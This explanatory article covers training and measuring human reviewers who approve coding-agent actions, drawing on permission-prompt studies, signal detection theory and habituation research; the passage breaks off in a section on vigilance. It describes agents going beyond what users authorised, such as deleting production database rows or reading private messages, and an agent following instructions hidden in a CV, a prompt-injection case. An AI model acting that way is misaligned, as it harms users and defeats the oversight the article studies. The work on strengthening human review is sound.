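# Training human reviewers of AI outputs to keep secure habits

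## What do reviewers of AI outputs do, and which habits matter for security?

Reviewers of AI outputs approve, reject, correct or escalate what an AI system produces or proposes to do before it takes effect. Some check written answers against documents. Others supervise coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to write software, run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Almost everything reviewers see is harmless, so their attention tends to fade. Training in secure habits is meant to keep them checking anyway, using methods from applied psychology: rewards, penalties, practice, redesigned prompts, and planted cases (test items with a known right answer, mixed into ordinary work).

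Organisations rely on human review partly because law and policy demand it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to the EU AI Act, which treats effective human oversight as a primary way to limit risk. Organisations also need review because testing before release leaves gaps. An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). None of this establishes that human review works. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents wears down the skills that oversight needs, and the remedies they propose come largely from research on automation and human-computer interaction. Most of the evidence on training reviewers also comes from other fields, such as email security,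 airport screening and hospital care, so the results may not hold for people supervising agents.

### An hour with a coding agent

An imaginary developer spends an hour adding a data-export feature to a billing service with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The decisions she faces are based on Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. She works in Manual mode, in which the program stops for her approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Manual mode is now usually a deliberate choice, because recent versions start most sessions in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

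She first reviews a plan. The agent reads the existing files and writes the plan, but doesn't edit the source code until she accepts it. The menu lets her approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. With one keystroke, she therefore decides both whether the design is right and how much of the later work she will see.

The reviewer then allows or refuses one action at each approval prompt. The agent proposes to run the tests, install a package, delete an old build folder and send a request to a remote server. She can allow an action once or from then on, and a standing permission also covers commands that nobody has written yet. According to Anthropic's security guidance, a shell command she approves can write anywhere her user account can, including outside the project folder.

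Later she reads the code change as a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. A mistake here often does no damage until someone runs or merges the code, so tests and colleagues have another chance to find it. A command, however, takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code.

A reviewer opens a supplier's sample project and sees a security warning because she has never marked that folder as trusted. To decide how to respond, she has to know where the folder came from and who could have written to it. Text in the folder might contain hidden instructions that steer an AI agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

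Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who review an agent's code carefully also review its actions carefully. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), but the interval is wide enough that there could also be a real difference, and the answers are self-reports from a volunteer sample. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets.

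According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Differences in attention may not explain the whole gap, since developers can also reject safe plans they dislike. Still, training reviewers to read code may not improve their decisions about which commands to approve.

Some oversight also happens before any prompt appears. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single company. The developers wrote lists of forbidden actions, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed its output afterwards, but they rarely watched it work.

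### From "being careful" to behaviour that someone can observe

It is hard to train reviewers to "be careful" because nobody can count instances of carefulness. Anthropic's more specific guidance is to review suggested commands before approving them, verify proposed changes to critical files, and report suspicious behaviour. Even "review" doesn't specify what the person should do. The table divides secure reviewing into five behaviours and separates what an observer could record from what depends on the case.

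| Behaviour | What an observer could record | What the reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole command before approving | The reviewer opens a long command to its end before pressing a key | What the command does, including any second command attached to the first |
| Checking destination and scope | The reviewer identifies the server, folder or account, and whether the permission covers one run or all later ones | Whether the task needs that much reach |
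| Verifying a claim at its source | The reviewer opens the file, test or document behind the agent's summary | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Refusing when unsure | The reviewer rejects the action, or requests an explanation or a narrower command | How much doubt is too much for this action |
| Reporting an anomaly | The reviewer sends the command and its context to whoever handles incidents | Whether this is an anomaly or an ordinary error |

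Several of these behaviours conflict with shortcuts that developers already use. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues skimmed summaries, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In unfamiliar territory they tended to trust the agent rather than refuse when unsure. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is too much material to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits (saved code changes) grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. A workable habit therefore has to take little time and effort, or apply only to actions that can do serious harm.

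The behaviours in the middle column of the table can become habits. A habit is a behaviour learned through repetition that a familiar context triggers with little deliberation. With enough practice, seeing a prompt could be enough to make a reviewer look at the end of the command and then at its destination, so starting the check would no longer depend on remembering to be careful.

Reviewers need to think afresh each time about the items in the right-hand column. A command that deletes a build folder may be routine in one directory but disastrous in another. Villamarín Salomón's dissertation on email security, *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (2009), offers a usable rule for such cases. A person may accept a risk only if the work requires it, no less risky alternative exists, and no means of reducing the risk is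 available. If the agent proposes to download an installation script and run it immediately, the developer has to ask whether the feature needs that software, whether a vetted package would do, and whether she could read the script first or run it in isolation. She can't answer these questions from the look of the prompt. If the decision becomes automatic, the reviewer has learned a habit of approving (or of refusing).

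A reviewer can also perform the behaviour without having the judgement. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the interviewee had not known a month earlier. This person had reviewed every line, which an observer would have recorded as a complete reading, and thought the lines "looked legit".

Reviewers who know about the risks do not reliably check for them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more incidents, so the survey does not show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little support to the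 idea that telling reviewers about risks is enough to make them check.

### Why a high catch rate can mean nothing

To judge a training method, we need a way to measure how well people review. The obvious candidate is the catch rate, the share of dangerous outputs or actions that reviewers reject or flag. We also need the false-block rate, the share of safe cases that they reject. In an invented example, four reviewers each handle the same 100 approval prompts, 10 dangerous and 90 safe.

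| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts rejected (of 10) | Safe prompts rejected (of 90) | Catch rate | False-block rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |
| Suspicious | 9 | 18 | 90% | 20% | 81 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate without exercising any judgment. Counting correct decisions is no better a guide, because a reviewer who approves everything scores 90, one more than the steady reviewer. That advantage grows as dangerous prompts become rarer.

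Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a reviewer tells dangerous cases from safe ones:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the steady reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 2.12. For the suspicious reviewer, the values are 1.28 and −0.84, so d' is again 2.12 and the two reviewers are equally skilled.

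The two reviewers differ in their criterion, meaning how much suspicion each needs before rejecting. A standard measure is c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-block rate)], which gives 0.22 for the steady reviewer and −0.22 for the suspicious one. A lower value means the reviewer rejects more readily.

The formula has no finite value for a reviewer who rejects everything, because z is infinite at 100%. But a reviewer who rejects 90% of prompts without reading them will on average reject 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones, so d' is zero. The same is true for any other percentage between 0 and 100.

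This matters for every claim that training works. A programme that turned steady reviewers into suspicious ones would raise the catch rate by ten points without making anyone better at recognising danger. The change might still be worth having where the damage is irreversible. Elsewhere, the extra blocked safe actions would be a serious drawback. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the steady reviewer already blocks about 100 safe actions for each dangerous prompt, and the suspicious reviewer blocks about 200.

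Villamarín Salomón similarly counted accepting justified risks as secure behaviour and rejecting them as insecure, so that nobody could look secure by refusing everything. The 3% rejection rate for Claude Code prompts has the opposite limitation. If nearly all prompts are safe, users' false-block rate cannot be much above 3%, but we can learn almost nothing from it about their catch rate. Measuring the catch rate requires showing people prompts that are known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in a controlled study where testers caught 13.6% of them.

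### Antecedent, behaviour, consequence

Many of the training methods that researchers have tried rest on operant conditioning, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of how the consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs. Applied behaviour analysis, the practical discipline that grew from it, breaks conduct into an antecedent, a behaviour and a consequence. For an approval prompt, the antecedent is the familiar look of the box, the behaviour is pressing the approve key, and the consequence is that the box disappears and work resumes. An antecedent that has often accompanied a rewarded behaviour makes that behaviour more likely.

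A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, whether or not the consequence is pleasant. If a company awards badges for reading commands in full and people read no more than before, the badges are not reinforcers, even if people enjoy them. Reinforcement is positive when the behaviour brings something, such as the finished feature that follows a run of approvals, and negative when it removes something unpleasant, such as the prompt that was blocking the developer's work.

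The disappearing prompt negatively reinforces approval, making it more frequent. Punishment, which is often confused with negative reinforcement, makes the behaviour before it less frequent. A developer who refuses a command and then loses ten minutes while the agent tries other routes may refuse less often afterwards. In that case, the delay has punished refusing, which security depends on. An employer could instead punish careless approval, for example by suspending a reviewer's access to the agent for approving a planted dangerous command.

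A schedule of reinforcement is the rule for which instances of a behaviour are reinforced. Approving a prompt is on a continuous schedule, because every approval dismisses the prompt. An employer who praised correct refusals could do so every time, after every third one (a fixed ratio), or after every third one on average with unpredictable gaps (a variable ratio). On an interval schedule, the employer would praise the first correct refusal after a certain time had passed.

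The choice affects how long a behaviour lasts once the rewards end. A learned behaviour weakens when its reinforcer no longer follows it, a process called extinction. For example, a new reviewer might read every command in full while an instructor praises them for it, then read less and less once the instructor has gone and the commands keep proving harmless. Villamarín Salomón, reviewing earlier experiments, notes that extinction is slower after intermittent than after continuous reinforcement.

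He used the same concepts to explain why people dismiss security dialogs. Dismissing a dialog is rewarded immediately, because the person gets on with the task. A breach may come to light much later, with no visible link to the click that allowed it, so it rarely works as a punishment. Heeding the dialog brings no reward and sometimes gets the person in trouble for unfinished work. A coding agent's user is in much the same position because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the person who wants the task done is also supposed to guard against harm.

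The transfer from email dialogs to agent prompts is plausible but remains an inference. Another, simpler explanation is that someone who has seen a thousand harmless prompts reasonably expects the next one to be harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the outcome approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, but the term doesn't explain why this happens. Researchers can at least test the operant account, which predicts that changing what follows a good or bad decision should change how often people check, even if the prompts look the same.

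## How often do reviewers catch dangerous AI actions?

In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, reviewers caught about one in seven dangerous commands. In other studies, the rate ranged from under 10% to about two thirds. The studies differed in how obvious the danger was, how often it appeared and whether people expected it, so no single catch rate applies to reviewers in general.

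### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

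The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance alone would move that figure only between about 12% and 16%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. From the published totals we can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
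| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, where a human check would have been most useful. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier flagged would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Untrained reviewers therefore added almost nothing to the classifier in this test, although someone who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more closely.

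Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the command. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

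There are other reasons for caution. The company was arguing for its own product, and announced in the same post that auto mode would become the default. The text describes the participants as professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes them as developers, so it is unclear how well they understood the commands. They may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, but they may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. Willison found the result for human reviewers believable, but wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim in the post, that auto mode stops prompt injection.

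The classifier probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since Anthropic's earlier post reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. However, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

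An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, examined 253 actions that resulted from deliberately ambiguous requests. The classifier's miss rate was well above the reported 17%, particularly because it does not check some file edits. The 89% therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier does worse when it is unclear whether the user has given permission.

### Usage data from real sessions

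Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in an earlier post). They reject 39% of plans, though some of those may be safe plans they dislike. The approval rate alone doesn't show that many people approve prompts reflexively, as Anthropic suggests, though they may. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%.

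The rejection rate becomes more useful alongside the controlled study. If we take 3% as the false-block rate and 13.6% as the catch rate, sensitivity is:

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

Random rejection would give zero, and the steady reviewer in the earlier invented example had 2.12, so the testers did only slightly better than chance. Their criterion, c, was 1.49, which means they rejected a command only when it looked very suspicious.

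This is only a rough guide, because one rate comes from paid testers in a study and the other from customers at work. Some of the customers' rejections may also have been correct. With the 7% rejection rate implied by the earlier post, d' would be only 0.38.

The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, but Anthropic did not publish how often they rejected safe commands, so we can't tell whether long sessions made them worse at recognising danger or only more willing to approve. If they rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, d' fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If that rate also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, d' stayed at 0.93 and only the criterion moved. Practice at spotting dangerous commands would address the first problem but might do little for the second.

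Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

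The company did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Without the real flagging rates, we can't tell which mode leads to less harm overall.

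### Independent tests of approval decisions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both rates in the same people. In one group, 34 participants from outside the software industry approved or denied each of an agent's actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven overreached, for example by reading private messages. The participants rejected about 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. Pooling their decisions gives a d' of about 1.8, more than twice the estimate for Anthropic's testers.

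Not every overreaching action was harmful, though. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the rejection rate rises to 68%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that a developer answering a permission request has to assess both the consequences of the action and whether it fits the task. Yan's classification covers only whether the action fits the task.

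In a second group of 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Removing most of the safe prompts did not visibly improve the results, at least in a session of about ten minutes.

A third group of 35 first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent did ask, they still approved 67% of the overreaching actions. Overall, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan added some of its members without random assignment, so the estimate needs some caution.

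A browser game provides far more decisions, under less controlled conditions. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, in about 40,000 plays, the average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players denied one routine command, which clears old build files, 45% of the time.

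People chose to play and were in a hurry, so the overall miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary work. The differences between types of threat are more informative, because the players faced them under similar conditions. They missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task's scope, such as reading stored credentials. They missed 52.5% of harmful actions inside scripts with familiar names, compared with 28.4% of other similar attacks. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, so the players could have seen the problem without opening another file.

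In both the game and Yan's experiment, at least a third of the actions were bad, and the game warned its players to expect them. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command that they had no reason to expect. Everyday work with agents is more like the testers' situation, so the 13.6% figure is probably the better guide, despite the study's weaknesses.

### Danger without an approval prompt

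Sometimes an agent takes a harmful step without asking for approval. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent, for example, followed instructions hidden in a CV while ranking job candidates. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, then said whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a static disclaimer, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

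Participants noticed more with stronger warnings. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted them. However, the text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 for the three conditions, while the results table gives 183, 60 and 60. Until Li and colleagues explain the discrepancy, the apparent benefit of the warnings is uncertain. They also report that technical specialists did worse than other participants under the static disclaimer, but the difference (6.8% against 9.6%) is too small to support that conclusion. Noticing a problem is easier than stopping it, so these figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's catch rates.

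People who supervise an agent can also avoid harm they haven't noticed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 participants used websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. They did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight by watching recordings of Operator, an agent that controls a web browser. Supervision increased the avoidance rate for 10 of the 16 designs, left four unchanged at 100% and reduced it for two. For the pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

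Supervisors often achieved this by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing no deception in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, because they tended to look only where the agent was looking. Part of the gain may therefore come from supervisors being more willing to stop the task. Every website contained a deceptive design, so the study could not measure how often supervisors would have stopped the agent needlessly on harmless sites.

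Programmers reviewing finished code face a similar difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied tests caught, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests missed. Although the instructions warned that passing the tests did not prove the code correct, participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

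The programmers' confidence did not help predict which defects they would miss. In 34 of 43 misses with a usable rating (79%), the programmer rated their confidence four or five out of five. Time was a better indicator. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference does not show that making people spend longer would help.

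Skill in Python, the programming language of the tasks, mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven members. Frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones.

Seeing a failure may have made participants more attentive for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the difference is very uncertain. All of these defects were errors of correctness, so a programmer who overlooks a billing error might still recognise a command that leaks data.

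### Actions that nobody reviews

Catch rates apply only to actions that somebody looks at, and users can turn off many of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

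*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these cases, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files, and a few cases involved both. Such reports don't include cases where users refused a harmful action, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

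Most teams could not calculate how often their own reviewers catch dangerous actions. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. A team would need to do at least that to find the dangerous actions its reviewers had approved.

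## Why do people stop reading warnings and approval prompts?

Approval fatigue could have at least five causes. Reviewers may stop noticing a prompt because it always looks the same, or learn that approving gets the work done. They may encounter danger so rarely that they stop expecting it, lose concentration during a long session, or trust the agent's judgement over their own. Each cause needs a different remedy. Changing the prompt's colour, for example, won't help a developer who reads the command and approves it anyway because refusing would delay her by ten minutes.

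Some people also never understood the warning. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), which examines how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities handle security notifications, notes that researchers disagree about why users dismiss so many of them. Some researchers blame repeated exposure, while others blame a misunderstanding of the warning or the system behind it. A reviewer who doesn't know what a command does needs instruction, even if she is attentive.

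### Browser warnings that people heeded

Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignore most security warnings. In an experiment by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those said they did so because they saw warnings every day. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists ten other studies of this kind, all of which measured people at a single point in time.

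Data from real browsing looked better. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. The figure for Chrome's SSL warnings was 70%, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

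The gap between 33% and 70% for the same kind of warning suggests that design matters a good deal, although people choose their own browser, so the two groups of users may differ. Browser makers had already replaced small phishing toolbars with full-page warnings, according to Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice stand out, and more people chose it.

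People heeded at least three quarters of malware and phishing warnings, while Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. One likely reason for the difference is that a browser shows a malware warning only when it has specific grounds to suspect a site. A coding agent in Manual mode asks permission for routine work too, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about the risk from seeing a prompt. The comparison is loose, since some people who continued past a browser warning may have known the site was safe.

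### Habituation

Habituation is a declining response to a stimulus that someone meets repeatedly without consequence. According to the theory that Vance and colleagues use, the first exposure leaves a mental model of the stimulus, and when later exposures match the model, people respond less without deciding to. Brain scans show the same decline as repetition suppression, a weaker response to an image the person has seen before. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) examined this effect for security warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

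People's attention to a warning drops within the first few exposures. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

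Skipping the text is sometimes harmless, because nobody needs to reread what they already know. It becomes dangerous when the content changes but the prompt looks the same, as with approval prompts. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Vance and colleagues report that only 14% noticed the change immediately.

To see how habituation develops over days, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and tracked their eye movements for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Every day, the participants saw 40 warnings four times each. Twenty always looked the same, while the other 20 had a polymorphic design, which changed their look each time with a symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom. The researchers also mixed in pictures of ordinary software,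 some of them new each day, to separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness.

The participants' eyes rested on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Within a day, the number of these fixations fell by about 0.31 each time an unchanging warning was shown again, and by about 0.20 each time a changing one was. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline by about a third but didn't stop it.

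Attention partly recovered overnight. Averaged over both designs, people lost about 0.25 fixations with each repetition, or 0.76 over the three repetitions in a day. They regained 0.37, roughly half, between the last showing on one day and the first on the next. The brain scans showed clear recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but not on the fifth. Attention to changing warnings did not recover any faster than attention to unchanging ones.

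Paying attention to a warning in a scanner is quite different from making a security decision, so the same researchers ran a field experiment. They set up an app store without revealing that they controlled it, and asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording sound at any time, and had passed a quiz on the list. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. Just over a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

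Fifty-five students saw a warning that always looked the same, though the permissions in it varied. The share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. The other 47 students saw a warning that changed its look each time, and their rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Both groups started at the same rate, so the changing design probably didn't work simply by being more eye-catching. The students still considered the forbidden permissions dangerous at the end, when they rated their concern about them at 6.0 out of 7 in a survey, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

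This experiment resembles approving agent actions more closely than most, because people had to spot a risky line in a familiar layout while trying to get something else done. However, the researchers analysed only decisions about risky apps, so we can't calculate d' or rule out that the changing warnings made students more suspicious of every app. The evidence for recovery was also weaker than in the scanner. The odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, but this was significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

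If habituation is the problem, a team should show fewer prompts and change how the important ones look. But *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, predicts that warnings that change in appearance will eventually lose their effect too, and three weeks is short compared with the months a developer may spend with one agent. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), someone used to ignoring warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, so a reviewer could ignore prompts even from an agent she has never used before.

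### Learned approval

As the operant account predicts, a reviewer can look closely at a prompt and still approve it because she has learned from experience that approving brings rewards and refusing doesn't.

Some assumed numbers show how one-sided this experience can be. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 is dangerous, and 1 bad approval in 5 has consequences that the reviewer can see. For a reviewer who approves everything, the chance of a visibly bad outcome per prompt is:

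1/500 × 1/5 = 1/2,500

The reviewer sees 2,499 good outcomes for each bad one. Four of the 2,499 are dangerous approvals that happened to do no visible harm, so they reinforce her habit of approving as much as the safe ones do. At 50 prompts a day, she would wait an average of 50 working days for a visible mistake. About 37% of such reviewers would get through their first 2,500 prompts without seeing one.

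The steady reviewer from the earlier example has a less comfortable time. She catches 80% of dangerous prompts and blocks 10% of safe ones, so out of 2,500 prompts she refuses four of the five dangerous ones and about 250 safe ones. Unless someone investigates, she can't tell which four were dangerous. On average, her refusals prevent 0.8 visible incidents and cause more than 250 interruptions.

Approving a prompt without reading it can be rational. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous and a careful look takes 20 seconds, the reviewer reads for nearly three hours, on average, for every dangerous prompt she meets. That is worthwhile if the prompt could destroy a customer database, but not if the agent works on a disposable copy. The actual rates for coding agents are unknown, and they surely vary between projects.

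The app-store experiment offers some indirect evidence. Installing a risky app did no harm, because the researchers had checked all the apps, while rejecting one meant choosing another. The instructions warned students that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps, but students saw no harm from the apps after a bad decision. The changing design didn't change these consequences, and the students who saw it still became 11 points less likely to reject a risky app. They may have learned that installing risky apps did no harm, but they may also have grown bored or used to the changes. A direct test has to change the consequences and keep the prompt the same.

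The implied remedy is to show reviewers the consequences of their decisions sooner. A team could tell reviewers quickly when a refusal was right, and make refusing less disruptive, for instance by having the agent continue with other work while someone checks the command.

### When danger is rare

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in cluttered pictures and varied how many pictures contained one. When targets were rare, the volunteers missed a much larger share of them. In later experiments, the same group traced most of the effect to volunteers becoming less willing to report a target, rather than less able to detect one.

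Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect this. For someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the best criterion is:

c = (1/d') × ln(safe prompts per dangerous prompt ÷ cost of a miss relative to a false block)

The table applies this to a reviewer with the same sensitivity as the steady reviewer, a d' of 2.12.

| Share of prompts that are dangerous | Cost of a miss relative to a false block | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-block rate |
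|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | 2.93 | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 0.76 | 62% | 3.5% |

On these figures, a reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible should let 97% of the dangerous prompts through. She would catch far more if she treated a miss as 100 times worse than a needless block. An employer who judges reviewers by their share of correct decisions, or by how rarely they delay the work, would therefore encourage a low catch rate. The experiments on visual search suggest that people's behaviour shifts in the same direction, even though they don't make these calculations.

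David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purplish dots blue. People's judgments of whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical shifted in a similar way. By the same process, a reviewer who rarely sees a destructive command might start to object to mildly untidy ones. She would then block more harmless commands, whereas the findings on visual search predict that she would block fewer.

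The tasks may explain the difference. Levari's volunteers rated clearly visible items one at a time on a sliding scale, while Wolfe's searched for an object among many others and decided when to stop looking. Approval prompts can pose either problem, since some dangerous commands are visibly questionable and others come at the end of a long, otherwise harmless line. The two effects probably won't cancel out, because they concern different kinds of prompt.

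If people stop reading prompts because dangerous ones are rare, reviewers need to see dangerous ones more often. A team could plant test cases, hold short retraining sessions with many dangerous prompts, or let software approve routine prompts so that a larger share of the rest are dangerous. Yan's participants did no better when a model filtered out routine actions, but this hardly tests the idea, because overreaching actions were common even without the filter.

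### Decline over time on task

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They detected fewer of the double jumps as the session went on, although the task didn't change. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

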